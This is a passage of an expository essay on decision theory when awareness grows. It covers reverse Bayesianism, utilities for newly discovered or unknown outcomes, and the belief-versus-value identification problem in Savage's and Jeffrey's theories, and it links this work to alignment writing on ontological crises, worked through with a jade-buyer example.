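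The jump also depends on the agent adopting the most likely candidate, a step that Schipper says has a non-Bayesian flavour. If she averaged the candidates, her probability for p would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after she thought of q. Doubt about the prior alone therefore does not break the rule.

Schipper presents the result as either a critique or a generalization of reverse Bayesianism, and he expects the rule to become more useful. Economists who study contracts need to compare likelihood ratios at different levels of awareness, and the rule lets them do so. That is a good reason to assume the rule in a model, but it does not mean that rationality requires it.

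### When the old claims are gone

Every rule so far relates a claim's probability before the discovery to its probability afterward. Piermont assumes that the agent can still describe every old event, and in Schipper's note each new state corresponds to exactly one old state. A reconceptualization need not meet either condition. Once the jade buyer describes rocks only by their mineral proportions, she no longer assigns probabilities to "jade" and "plain stone", so she has no ratio between them to keep.

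She could restore one by choosing a cutoff. Suppose she now has these probabilities for what is in the box.

| Share of jadeitic pyroxene | Probability | Ratio of "jade" to the rest if the cutoff is at the bottom of this row |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95 per cent | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 90 to 95 per cent | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| 50 to 90 per cent | 0.10 | 1.86 |
| Below 50 per cent | 0.35 | |

Her old ratio was 1.5. If her probabilities vary smoothly, some cutoff between 50 and 90 per cent gives exactly that ratio. But if she chooses the cutoff to match the old ratio, she satisfies reverse Bayesianism whatever she believes about the rock, and the rule no longer constrains her.

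Alternatively, she could decide how the old and new descriptions correspond before she considers her beliefs, which is the order that Roussos recommends. De Blanc's map φ is one such correspondence, though he uses it for utilities. A natural requirement would be that her new probabilities, translated back through φ, give her old ones:

P₀(old state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × P₁(new state), summing over the new states.

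When φ is an ordinary projection, this is the condition that reverse Bayesianism imposes on refinement. Suppose φ counts rocks above 95 per cent as jade, rocks from 90 to 95 per cent as jade with probability 0.5, and the rest as plain stone. Her new probabilities translate back to 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 for jade, but she used to assign it 0.6. She could change her probabilities for the rocks, change the map, or accept that she has learned something about the box from the new classification. The requirement does not determine which of these she should do.

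## The utility of outcomes nobody had thought of

A buyer who has settled her new probabilities still cannot choose until she knows how much she values what the box might hold. Suppose she hears of maw-sit-sit and gives it a probability of 0.2, which leaves 0.48 for jade and 0.32 for plain stone. If u is her utility for the new stone, the box is worth

0.48 × 1 + 0.32 × 0 + 0.2 × u = 0.48 + 0.2u.

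The payment is still worth 0.5, so she should take the box only if u is above 0.1. Neither her old preferences nor reverse Bayesianism determines u.

### Finding the utility from later choices

In Karni and Vierø's theorem on new consequences, the buyer keeps her utilities for jade, plain stone and money and adds one for maw-sit-sit. The new utility comes from her choices after the discovery, when she can rank lotteries with the new stone as a prize.

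If she likes maw-sit-sit more than plain stone but less than jade, some lottery between plain stone and jade is exactly as good to her as maw-sit-sit. If that lottery gives her a 30 per cent chance of jade, then u = 0.3. If she likes maw-sit-sit more than jade, she might be indifferent between jade for certain and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of maw-sit-sit and a 20 per cent chance of plain stone. Then 1 = 0.8u, so u = 1.25. If she likes maw-sit-sit less than plain stone, she might be indifferent between plain stone for certain and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of jade and an 80 per cent chance of maw-sit-sit. Then 0 = 0.2 + 0.8u, so u = −0.25.

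The new utility can therefore be above or below all the old ones, which de Blanc's method does not allow because it averages old utilities. Karni and Vierø's historical examples suggest that this difference matters. Columbus could plan for reaching India, turning back or losing ships, but not for finding a new continent. Europeans knew about venereal disease before 1492, but they did not know that sex could lead to syphilis.

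If the stone has probability p, the buyer should take the box when the stone's utility u is above 0.6 − 0.1/p.

| Probability of maw-sit-sit | Value of the box | She takes the box if u is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 + 0.1u | −0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 + 0.2u | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 + 0.5u | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 + 0.8u | 0.475 |

At a probability of 0.1, she should take the box even if she finds the new stone somewhat worse than plain stone. She therefore doesn't always need an exact utility for the new stone, and a rough idea of whether she would like it may be enough.

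But the procedure only records a preference she has already formed. A person can look at a piece of maw-sit-sit and find that she likes it. An agent whose programmers wrote a utility for jade, plain stone and money has no such reaction, so it makes no later choices from which anyone could work out u.

In Karni and Vierø's theory, a new act is a new way to reach old consequences, so discovering one does not create this problem. They argue, for example, that the nuclear chain reaction Fermi achieved in 1942 was a new way to produce electricity and explosions, which people already knew about. But this depends on how finely one describes the consequences, since someone who had never imagined a single bomb destroying a city may have had no utility for that outcome.

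### When an old outcome splits in two

Damour's discovery splits an outcome that already has a utility. Suppose the buyer divides her 0.6 probability of jade into 0.45 for nephrite and 0.15 for jadeite, so that nephrite gets three-quarters of it. Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences doesn't determine the utilities of nephrite and jadeite, since it applies only to consequences on both the old list and the new one. Jade is no longer on the list, which leaves only money and plain stone on both, so the axiom requires only that she still prefer the money to the stone.

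She could insist that jade keep its old value on average. If a is her utility for nephrite and b her utility for jadeite, this means

0.75a + 0.25b = 1.

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation, and each gives the box a value of 0.6. She could instead decide that by "jade" she had only meant nephrite, and that jadeite is no better to her than plain stone.

| How she interprets her old utility of 1 | Nephrite | Jadeite | Value of the box |
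|---|---|---|---|
| It applies to both minerals | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| It was an average, and she prefers nephrite | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| It was an average, and she cares only about nephrite | 1.33 | 0 | 0.60 |
| It applied to nephrite alone | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

In the last row she refuses the box and takes the payment, although the box is no less likely to hold jade than before. The buyers in the last two rows both care only about nephrite, yet they choose differently. One takes her old utility to be the value of a gamble she did not know she was taking, between two minerals. The other takes it to be the value of nephrite, which she mistakenly extended to anything called jade. An observer could tell them apart by offering each a chance of nephrite. The first would give up the payment for a 37.5 per cent chance, while the second would want at least 50 per cent.

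Averaging leaves her decision about this box unchanged, which makes it seem the more conservative choice, but it can change her decisions about other boxes. Suppose another dealer's boxes also hold jade with a probability of 0.6, but their jade is nephrite or jadeite with equal chances. The average value of jade stays at 1 there only if 0.5a + 0.5b = 1, and the only solution to both this equation and the one for the first box is a = b = 1. She can therefore keep the old value of jade in every box only by valuing the two minerals equally, as she would under de Blanc's map. If she values nephrite at 1.33 and jadeite at 0, the other dealer's box is worth 0.4 to her and she refuses it, though she would once have taken either box.

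So if she cares about the difference between the minerals, the discovery must change some of her choices. Which choices change depends on which properties of jade she valued, and a utility attached to the word "jade" does not contain that information.

### Putting a value on the unknown in advance

Both of these buyers learn what they might find before they have to value it. A person who remembers earlier surprises may expect more of them, and may want to seek or avoid them. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give such a person a utility for consequences that she can't describe and that may not even exist. They concede that the decision maker in their earlier theory can be seen as myopic, because at every stage she behaves as if her list of consequences were complete.

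One approach adds an item, x, meaning "none of the above", to the list of known consequences. Each state matches every act with either a known consequence or x. With two acts and two known consequences, there are nine states, four of which contain no x.

Assigning a utility to x is hard because nobody can offer x for certain. A dealer can promise the buyer "whatever new thing turns up", but if the box turns out to hold jade, he has nothing new to give her. Karni and Vierø therefore allow a bet to pay x only in states where something new turns up. Within those states, the buyer can compare receiving the new thing with receiving, say, a 30 per cent chance of jade and a 70 per cent chance of plain stone. If she is indifferent, her utility for x is 0.3, on a scale where jade is 1 and plain stone is 0. A further axiom, *separability*, requires that this comparison not depend on what the bets pay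 in the other states. Without it, the utility of x could vary from bet to bet.

A buyer who gives a probability of 0.2 to the box holding something she can't name values the box at 0.48 + 0.2u(x). The calculation is the same as for maw-sit-sit, but she can do it before anyone has mentioned the stone. Karni and Vierø interpret a high u(x) as excitement or optimism about the unknown, and a low u(x) as fear or pessimism.

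Their example is a choice between an established medicine and a newly approved one that did better in trials but might have long-term side effects nobody has seen. Suppose success has utility 1 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds with probability 0.63, fails with probability 0.27 and has an unknown effect x with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0.63 + 0.1u(x), so a patient should take it unless her u(x) is below −0.3.

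A patient who fears the unknown enough might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed and still take the old one. Karni and Vierø use this pattern to detect whether someone is aware that she may be unaware of something. If she thought that success and failure were the only possible results, a bet that gave her success exactly when the new medicine succeeded would be as good to her as the medicine itself, so she would rank the bets and the medicines in the same order.

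In Simon Grant and John Quiggin's model, as Karni and Vierø describe it, a surprise is either favourable, meaning better than every known consequence, or unfavourable, meaning worse than all of them. Any act that might bring a favourable surprise therefore beats every act that brings no surprise. In Karni and Vierø's own model, x can have any utility, which seems more reasonable for a buyer whose unknown stone may be just another pretty rock.

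Discoveries can also change how much a person thinks remains unknown. Explorers who mapped a new region had less of the Earth left to discover, but finding the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask. Karni and Vierø measure this change by how willing the person is to bet that something unforeseen will happen, before and after the discovery. Suppose the buyer learns of maw-sit-sit and gives it 0.1. The table shows one possibility for each kind of reaction.

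| | Jade | Plain stone | Maw-sit-sit | Something still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.48 | 0.32 | | 0.20 |
| She thinks less remains unknown | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| She thinks as much remains unknown | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| She thinks more remains unknown | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Jade and plain stone keep their ratio of three to two in every row. But the axioms connect her utilities before and after the discovery only for consequences she already knew. They do not connect her earlier u(x) with the utility she gives maw-sit-sit when she learns what it is, or with her utility for whatever remains unknown. She could dread the unknown, find that she loves maw-sit-sit, and still dread the unknown just as much.

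### Some unknowns are worse than others

With a single u(x), surprises from different sources have the same value. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, finds this implausible. A person may expect the unknown effects of artificial intelligence to be good in radiology and bad in warfare. Surprises in medicine can also be welcome, as when researchers testing sildenafil for angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease, noticed that it caused erections. The drug was later sold as Viagra.

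Ignoring these differences can make a sensible person look irrational. Vierø imagines two vaccines with different names but the same scientific description. A person expects any unknown effect of vaccine 1 to be good and any unknown effect of vaccine 2 to be bad, so he prefers vaccine 1 to no vaccine and no vaccine to vaccine 2. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that the person prefers a vaccine to none and none to a vaccine.

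The observer can't solve this by adding "a good surprise" and "a bad surprise" to the list of consequences. Anyone can check whether something off the list has happened, but not whether the person had expected it to feel good, so nobody could settle a bet on it. Vierø keeps a single x on the observer's list and lets its utility depend on both the act and the state. In the jade example, suppose two dealers each offer a box that holds jade with probability 0.48, plain stone with probability 0.32 and something unknown with probability 0.2. If the buyer trusts the first dealer and gives his unknowns a utility of 0.5, his box is worth 0.58. If she gives the second dealer's unknowns a utility of 0, his box is worth 0.48. She takes the first dealer's box over the payment, but prefers the payment to the second dealer's box.

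To test whether a person has more than one unknown outcome in mind, an observer can offer her two acts that have the same known results in every state except one, where both lead to something unknown. If she strictly prefers one of the acts, she must have more than one in mind. The test can't show how many, because an unknown of middling value is equivalent to a mixture of the best and the worst, so someone with three unknowns in mind can behave exactly like someone with two.

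Vierø's model describes the vaccine case better than a single u(x) does, but it predicts less. An observer cannot use the buyer's value for one dealer's surprises to predict how she will value a third dealer's.

### Outcomes without an explanation

Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, study people who can list the possible payoffs of an act but not the circumstances that would produce them. Their example is an oil trader who can think of only two things that might affect the price of oil in six months, war or peace in the Middle East. She thinks the price could be between $70 and $115 a barrel if there is peace, and between $85 and $130 if there is war. She knows that she is missing whatever determines the price within each range. She can also bet on a racehorse that she is sure will win if it has recovered from tendinitis and lose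 otherwise. Walker and Dietz say that she *understands* the horse bet but not the oil contract.

A bettor can choose between $100 if a horse wins and $100 if oil ends above $110, and she prefers the bet on the horse. She also prefers $100 if the horse loses to $100 if oil ends at or below $110. No probabilities can justify both choices under expected utility, because the first implies that the horse is more likely to win than oil is to end above $110, and the second implies the opposite. She prefers bets she understands, and Walker and Dietz think she may be justified.

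In their formula, the value of an act is

Σ π(s) × u(average of φ(payoff) in state s), summing over the states she can conceive of,

where π(s) is the probability of state s. The function φ represents her attitude to uncertainty she can't explain, v represents her attitude to ordinary risk, and u converts one scale into the other (it first undoes φ and then applies v). If φ and v are the same, u changes nothing and she maximizes expected utility. They call her *ignorance averse* if she always prefers a risk she understands to one with the same chances that she does not, and they prove that this is equivalent to u being convex, or curving upwards.

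In the jade example, jade pays 1 and plain stone pays 0, with v(payoff) = payoff and φ(payoff) = √payoff, so u squares its input. If the buyer's two states are "the box holds jade" and "the box holds plain stone", she understands the box and values it at 0.6, as before. If she can think of only one state, in which the box is worth 1 with probability 0.6 or 0 with probability 0.4 for reasons she can't imagine, the average of φ is 0.6 and she values the box at 0.6² = 0.36. She now prefers the payment, although the chances are the same.

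Walker and Dietz have climate policy in mind. A policymaker might have to choose between replacing fossil-fuel power stations with wind farms and pouring iron into the ocean to stimulate plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. If both have the same expected net benefit but the iron scheme has a wider range of possible results that she can't explain, an ignorance-averse policymaker will choose the wind farms.

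The model requires a known range of payoffs, which Walker and Dietz think of as amounts of money. This is reasonable for an investment, because even an unforeseen event ends in some gain or loss. But the model doesn't help the jade buyer with maw-sit-sit unless she can already put a price on a stone she has never heard of.

### The value of discovering that one's model is wrong

A surprise can also be useful because of what a person does afterward. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study agents who act on causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. In one of their examples, a tribe prays before every sunrise because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe has never missed a morning, so it has never seen evidence against this belief.

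For an agent who suspects that her model may be incomplete, Halpern and colleagues add a number v*, her best guess at the value of a discovery that makes her abandon her current beliefs. They also add a probability ξ(a) that act a will lead to such a surprise. The value of the act is then

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected utility now + discounted value of later choices).

In their example, the tribe assigns a utility of 9 to a day that begins with prayer and expects 0 from a day without it. Suppose that each day counts for 0.9 as much as the day before, so that praying forever is worth 90. Suppose also that praying never leads to a surprise, but skipping one morning does so with probability 0.1. Skipping once and then going back to prayer is worth

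0.1v* + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 90) = 0.1v* + 72.9,

which is more than 90 only if v* is above 171. If a day with prayer were worth 1 instead of 9, a v* above 19 would be enough. Halpern and colleagues draw the same general conclusion, that the chance of finding something new is attractive only when the known options pay badly.

A discovery can also leave an agent worse off. In another of their examples, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and people respond by breeding cobras. He expected the bounty to raise his utility from −2 to −1, but his utility fell to −5. Under his improved model, the best choice is to withdraw the bounty, which returns his utility to −2. With the same discount factor of 0.9, never offering the bounty would have been worth −20 in total, while offering it and then withdrawing it was worth −5 + 0.9 × (−20) = −23.

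Unlike u(x), v* covers everything that follows the surprise, including better choices later. It has the same value for every act, so a surprise from skipping prayer counts the same as a surprise from any other act. Vierø had dropped this simplification in her own model. Halpern and colleagues also don't explain how an agent should arrive at v*.

An older approach avoids putting a value on the surprise itself. David Kreps showed that a person who expects her preferences to change may want to keep her options open, which he called a preference for flexibility. In Vierø's summary, Kreps and later Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini inferred a person's possible future preferences from how she chooses among menus, where each menu is a set of options she will choose from later. Suppose the buyer gives maw-sit-sit a probability of 0.2 and thinks it equally likely that she will come to value it at 0 or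 at 0.5. If she commits to the box now, it will be worth either 0.48 or 0.58 to her, an average of 0.53. If she waits until she knows her own taste, she can take the payment, worth 0.50, when the box is worth 0.48, and take the box when it is worth 0.58. That averages 0.54, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.01 to wait.

This works even if she can't say what would change her mind, as long as she can think about how her ranking of the box and the payment might change. It doesn't help her if she has to decide today, which is the case Vierø's model covers.

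### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't value some of life's most important choices in advance. Steele and Stefánsson (2022) describe and reply to her view in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*. A *transformative experience* teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way. Paul's examples include becoming a parent and gaining sight after being blind. She builds on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and doubts that even other people's testimony could teach Mary what it is like to see colour. Paul concludes that if what parenthood is like matters to someone's choice, and only parents know what it is like, the principles of rational choice can't guide that choice.

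Steele and Stefánsson accept that such a person faces an unusual kind of uncertainty. They identify it as limited awareness, meaning that she lacks a list of the possible experiences. Their main argument is by elimination. Not knowing which of several experiences she will have is ordinary, and being unable to give them exact probabilities does not seem extraordinary enough either. With limited awareness, she might discover a kind of tiredness that still lets her function reasonably well, which would be an expansion. Or she might realize that her enjoyment of other people's company as a parent depends on how sociable her child is, which would be a refinement.

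They think rational choice is still possible despite this. They add a catch-all event to her decision and point out that we can infer its value from her preferences. Suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2, and that in the events she can describe, parenthood is better for her by 0.1 on average. If she still prefers to stay childless, she must think parenthood is worse by more than 0.4 in the catch-all event, because 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.4.

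As they recognize, this wouldn't satisfy Paul, who wants to know what reason the person could have for that number. They propose a principle called *Awareness Reflection*. If she supposes that her awareness will grow, that nothing else about her will change for the worse, and that she will then value an outcome at some level, she should value it at that level now, under the same supposition. She should defer to someone exactly like herself but more aware. If she is sure that her awareness will grow in this way, expects her probabilities for the events to stay the same, and does not mind which values she ends up with, her present value for an outcome is a weighted average:

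v(outcome) = Σ P(future values i) × vᵢ(outcome), summing over the future values she thinks possible.

For example, the jade buyer might have seen how collectors with tastes like hers reacted to unfamiliar stones. She therefore assigns a probability of 0.5 to valuing a new stone in the box at 0, 0.3 to valuing it at 0.5, and 0.2 to valuing it at 1. Her expected value for such a stone is 0.35, so the box is worth 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.55 and she takes it.

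A buyer who comes to care only about nephrite, and keeps its utility at 1, values the jade in the original box at 0.75 on average. This is coherent under Reflection if she had expected some discovery about jade and thought it equally likely to leave her valuing jade at 0.75 or at 1.25, because Reflection requires only that her expected future value be 1. If she had expected no such discovery, the principle does not apply. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that it may rarely apply, since she must actually have thought about her possible future values.

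One objection Steele and Stefánsson consider is that nobody could have probabilities for how she would value something she can't describe. They reply that similar decisions in the past provide evidence. Grant and Quiggin had already suggested reasoning from experience in this way, but they took the lesson to be that the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think the lesson should depend on the kind of decision. Someone changing careers might conclude from earlier changes that surprises are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. This seems right for careers, where people have plenty of experience, but it gives less guidance for choices that nobody has faced before.

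The other objection is that parenthood might change a person's fundamental values. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she should defer only to future selves who are more enlightened, and that she surely has some confidence that one of them is possible. But she can only use her present values to judge which selves are more enlightened. If a future self cares more about her child than about anything she values now, she may not be able to tell from her present values whether that self is more enlightened or just different.

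Steele and Stefánsson also criticize Karni and Vierø's utility for the unknown. They regard a general attitude to encountering the unknown as "a far last resort", because it reduces everything the catch-all might contain to something like surprise about one's own attitudes. The criticism applies more to Karni and Vierø's interpretation, which involves fear and excitement, than to their theorem, which yields a number without specifying its source. Vierø later described this number as the decision maker's expected value of the unknown. A buyer could arrive at it through Awareness Reflection, and the 0.35 above could serve as her u(x).

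### Do attitudes to risk survive a discovery?

Karni and Vierø note that almost all work on unawareness assumes invariant risk preferences, often implicitly. This axiom holds the buyer's utilities for old consequences fixed. It may fail because the value of money depends on what it can buy. If the jade buyer learns that the payment would buy a piece of maw-sit-sit, and she loves the stone, she might no longer be indifferent between the payment and an even chance of jade.

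The experimental evidence is mixed. Karni and Vierø report that Ma and Schipper tested the axiom and could not reject it, while Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that people's risk preferences changed after they faced a situation whose possible states they did not fully know. Ma and Schipper object that participants in the second experiment probably still suspected afterwards that they were unaware of something. If so, their choices might reflect a new attitude to the unknown rather than to risk.

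Suppose that after several surprises the buyer suspects that every lottery has an outcome nobody has listed, and gives that outcome a probability of 0.1 and a utility of −1. A lottery that advertises a chance q of jade, and plain stone otherwise, is now worth 0.9q − 0.1 to her. The advertised chance of jade must now be two-thirds to match the payment, where an even chance used to be enough. She would look more averse to risk, although her utilities for jade, plain stone and money have not changed.

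Some people seem to become more suspicious in this way. In Becker and colleagues' urn experiment, more participants allowed for an unknown prize after the surprise than before it.

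## Did the beliefs change, or the values?

When the buyer learns that jade is two minerals and refuses the box, an observer may again wonder whether her tastes have changed or only her expectations. Suppose she cares only about nephrite, so the box is now worth 0.45 to her. On a *belief account*, she now thinks the probability that the box holds jade is 0.45, down from 0.6, and she still values jade at 1. On a *value account*, she still thinks the probability is 0.6, but she now values jade at only 0.75. Both accounts give the box the same value, since 0.45 × 1 = 0.6 × 0.75.

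### What each literature holds fixed

Economists who study growing awareness mostly keep tastes fixed and revise beliefs. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, take a practical reason for this from Kelvin Lancaster. He complained in 1966 that under the traditional theory of the consumer, economists discard the old utility function and start again with another when a new product appears. Even if they knew all of a person's preferences among the old goods, they could infer nothing about her preferences once the new one arrived. Karni and Vierø therefore specify that her attitudes to risk and the relative likelihoods she assigns to the old events persist.

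Alignment researchers usually take the change in beliefs as given and ask what happens to the values. De Blanc's agent believes that its new model is more accurate. His method only has to work out what the old utility function implies under that model, regardless of how the agent reached its belief or how confident it is.

| | Economics of unawareness | Ontological crises |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Old probability ratios stay, and the agent adds probabilities for what is new | The agent already believes the new model |
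| Values | Old consequences keep their utilities | The old utility function stays, but needs a translation |
| Left open | The probability and utility of the new possibility | Which translation is right |

Both generalizations have exceptions. On the economists' side, Schipper lets utilities differ between levels of awareness. In *Probabilistic Sophistication*, Karni and Vierø themselves allow a discovery to reverse a choice between old options. They drop the requirement that people maximize expected utility. A person still assigns a probability to every state and ranks acts by the resulting lotteries, but she may, for example, give extra weight to certainty.

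Suppose the jade buyer is cautious and prefers the sure payment to the box. Then she learns that the dealer may be a cheat, which she had thought impossible, and that a cheat would hand her plain stone whatever she chose. If she thinks the probability that he is a cheat is 0.5, choosing the payment gives her a 50 per cent chance of money, and choosing the box gives her a 30 per cent chance of jade. Now that the payment is no longer certain, she may prefer the box. She still puts the odds of jade to plain stone in an honest dealer's box at three to two, and her ranking of lotteries need not have changed. So this exception changes her choices but not her tastes, as economists measure them.

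In the alignment literature, Arbital describes an agent that can conceive only of classical atoms, and its beliefs go wrong before its values do. De Blanc closes by suggesting one large model with utilities for some of its states, which would also turn a change of model into ordinary learning, but he doesn't develop the idea.

### What choices reveal

An observer can't tell which account is true of the buyer just by watching her choose. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and choices depend only on the products. Suppose the utility u(c, s) of a consequence c may depend on the state s. If we pick any positive number w(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by w(s), and divide the utilities in that state by w(s), every product P(s) × u(c, s) stays the same. The new probabilities may not add up to one, but scaling them all by the same factor fixes that without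 changing any choice.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year, but money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. Suppose it would be worth three times as much. She will then bet on his recovery as if its probability were 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 per cent. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will wrongly conclude that she gives him a 25 per cent chance.

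That assumption, *state-independent utility*, lets Savage and his successors derive a unique probability from choices. The example goes back to letters between Savage and Robert Aumann, in which Savage conceded that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Under this assumption, the observer must adopt a belief account of the buyer's refusal. If he treats "a piece of jade" as one prize, worth 1 in every state, her refusal can only mean that she thinks the box is less likely than not to hold jade. But the assumption is false for this buyer, because a piece of jade is worth 1 to her if it is nephrite and 0 if it is jadeite.

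Savage's remedy is to describe outcomes in more detail. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a bathing suit is worth more to someone whose friends are going to the beach than to someone whose friends are going to play tennis. The outcome should therefore be "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" rather than "I have a bathing suit." The drawback is that Savage also assumes that for each outcome, some act produces it in every state, including an act that brings a bathing suit to the beach when everyone has gone to the tennis courts.

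The buyer can avoid this difficulty more easily than most people. A dealer can promise her a piece of nephrite from his drawer if the box holds jadeite, or if it holds plain stone. As long as the piece from the drawer is worth the same to her whatever is in the box, her bets reveal probabilities of 0.45 for nephrite, 0.15 for jadeite and 0.4 for plain stone. This assumption seems safe for a stranger's box but less safe for a box she already owns, because if that box holds nephrite, the piece from the drawer would be her second and may please her less.

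When a person has a stake in every state, Tsakas proposes asking her about something she has no stake in. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo, and his wife thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 40 per cent. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received, so her stake in his recovery doesn't distort her bets on whether he got the drug.

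- If he recovers, her probability that he had the placebo is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.
- If he doesn't, it is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

The weighted average of these two numbers must equal the known 0.5, so her overall probability of recovery is 0.25. Her probability of recovery with the placebo is then 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1, the belief the observer was looking for. The method still assumes that she has no stake in the drug itself. Choices can't test this assumption, but the experimenter can choose a question for which it is plausible.

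Even perfect measurement would not show whether the jade buyer's beliefs or her values changed. The belief account and the value account can have the same three probabilities for the minerals and the same utilities, 1 for nephrite and 0 for jadeite, so they predict the same choice in every future situation. They differ on whether the old utility of 1 belonged to nephrite, which she failed to tell from jadeite, or to everything called jade, which she has come to value less. Her earlier choices can't settle this, because she made them when she couldn't tell the minerals apart.

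### Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in which both accounts can be true at once. Savage assigns probabilities to events and utilities to outcomes. Jeffrey uses only propositions, such as "the box holds jade" and "I take the box", and gives each one both a probability P and a *desirability* V. He interprets desirability as news value, or how glad or sorry the person would be to learn that the proposition was true. If A and B can't both be true, then

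V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For the buyer, "the box holds jade" now means "it holds nephrite or it holds jadeite". She gives nephrite a probability of 0.45 and a desirability of 1, and jadeite a probability of 0.15 and a desirability of 0. Jade therefore has a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of (0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 0) / 0.6 = 0.75. She doesn't have to choose between describing the contents as "jade" and as "nephrite or jadeite".

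However, the theory separates beliefs from desires even less sharply than Savage's. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 that preferences satisfying his axioms have a representation of this kind, but usually not just one. Set the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. Then any pair P and V can be replaced by

P′ = P × (1 + λV) and V′ = V × (1 + λ) / (1 + λV),

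where λ is any number above −1 that keeps 1 + λV safely positive for every proposition. The new pair ranks all propositions exactly as the old one did.

Before the buyer knew about the two minerals, she gave jade a probability of 0.6. On the new scale, which subtracts the box's average value of 0.6, jade has a desirability of 0.4 and plain stone −0.6. With λ = −0.625, the formula gives the following.

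| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box holds jade | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| The box holds plain stone | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.55 | −0.16 |
| One or the other | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One pair of attitudes makes jade more likely than plain stone and the other makes it less likely, but no preference among these propositions could show which pair she has.

Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* shows how strange an equivalent pair can be. Demski credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who built on an observation by Vladimir Nesov. If one plots each proposition's probability times its desirability against its probability, switching to an equivalent pair rotates the graph. In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the right path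 is worth 0.5 and the left path −0.5. She treats her choice of path as no evidence about which world she is in, and she goes left. After a rotation of 30 degrees, her probability for Left World is about 25 per cent if she goes left and 69 per cent if she goes right, but she still goes left. Some readers doubted that this was more than a mathematical trick.

*Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) describes two known ways to pin down a single probability. One is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower limit, a condition Mongin and Baccelli find artificial. The other, from the philosopher James Joyce, is to add a separate ranking of propositions by how likely they are. This works, but it departs from the tradition of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. An observer who has only choices to go on can't use it, because the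 ranking is part of the information about beliefs that the observer is trying to obtain.

### Demski's case against utility functions

Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that Jeffrey's approach has an advantage for agents whose picture of the world changes. He criticizes a view he calls *reductive utility*, in which a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and a rational agent has a computable function that assigns a utility to each world. If the universe is made of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. The agent then faces an ontological crisis when its theory of physics changes.

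Demski prefers to start from whatever the agent can think about. This treats tables and quarks alike, since the agent infers both from experience. The agent assigns values directly to propositions, so it doesn't have to evaluate complete worlds or even assume that they exist. In another of his examples, a button is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. No program could calculate that utility from a complete history in which the button is never pressed, because it would have to check infinitely many days. An agent that values propositions needs only a probability that it will eventually press the button, which it can revise each day.

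This would remove part of de Blanc's problem. His temperature agent could keep its desirability for "the region is at 20 degrees" when it learned quantum physics, because that proposition would still be on its list. To evaluate a new quantum description n, the agent would average over the old descriptions o:

V(n) = Σ P(o | n) × V(o and n).

If the agent cares only about the old descriptions, V(o and n) equals V(o), and the formula has the same form as de Blanc's translated utility function. De Blanc obtains the map between old and new descriptions by fitting the structures of two models together, whereas here the map consists of the agent's own conditional probabilities. What the goal refers to therefore becomes partly a question of belief. This is an improvement for temperature, since an agent can use thermometers to learn which quantum states are warm.

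Jeffrey's formula helps less with jade. If a buyer now describes rocks by their mineral proportions, she needs a probability that a rock with 92 per cent jadeitic pyroxene is jade. She can't find it by testing the rock, because she already knows its composition. The formula also doesn't determine how she should value the two minerals after Damour's discovery. It only requires that the value of jade be the average of their values, which leaves her as many choices as before.

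A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that the problem is real but thought that Jeffrey's framework offers "only some hint of a solution at best". A complete solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and include a proof that such an agent behaves well. Demski hopes to supply this with logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can keep improving its estimates. Roughly, the agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit with bets. The reviewer was not convinced, and also thought the problem could be solved while keeping a utility function.

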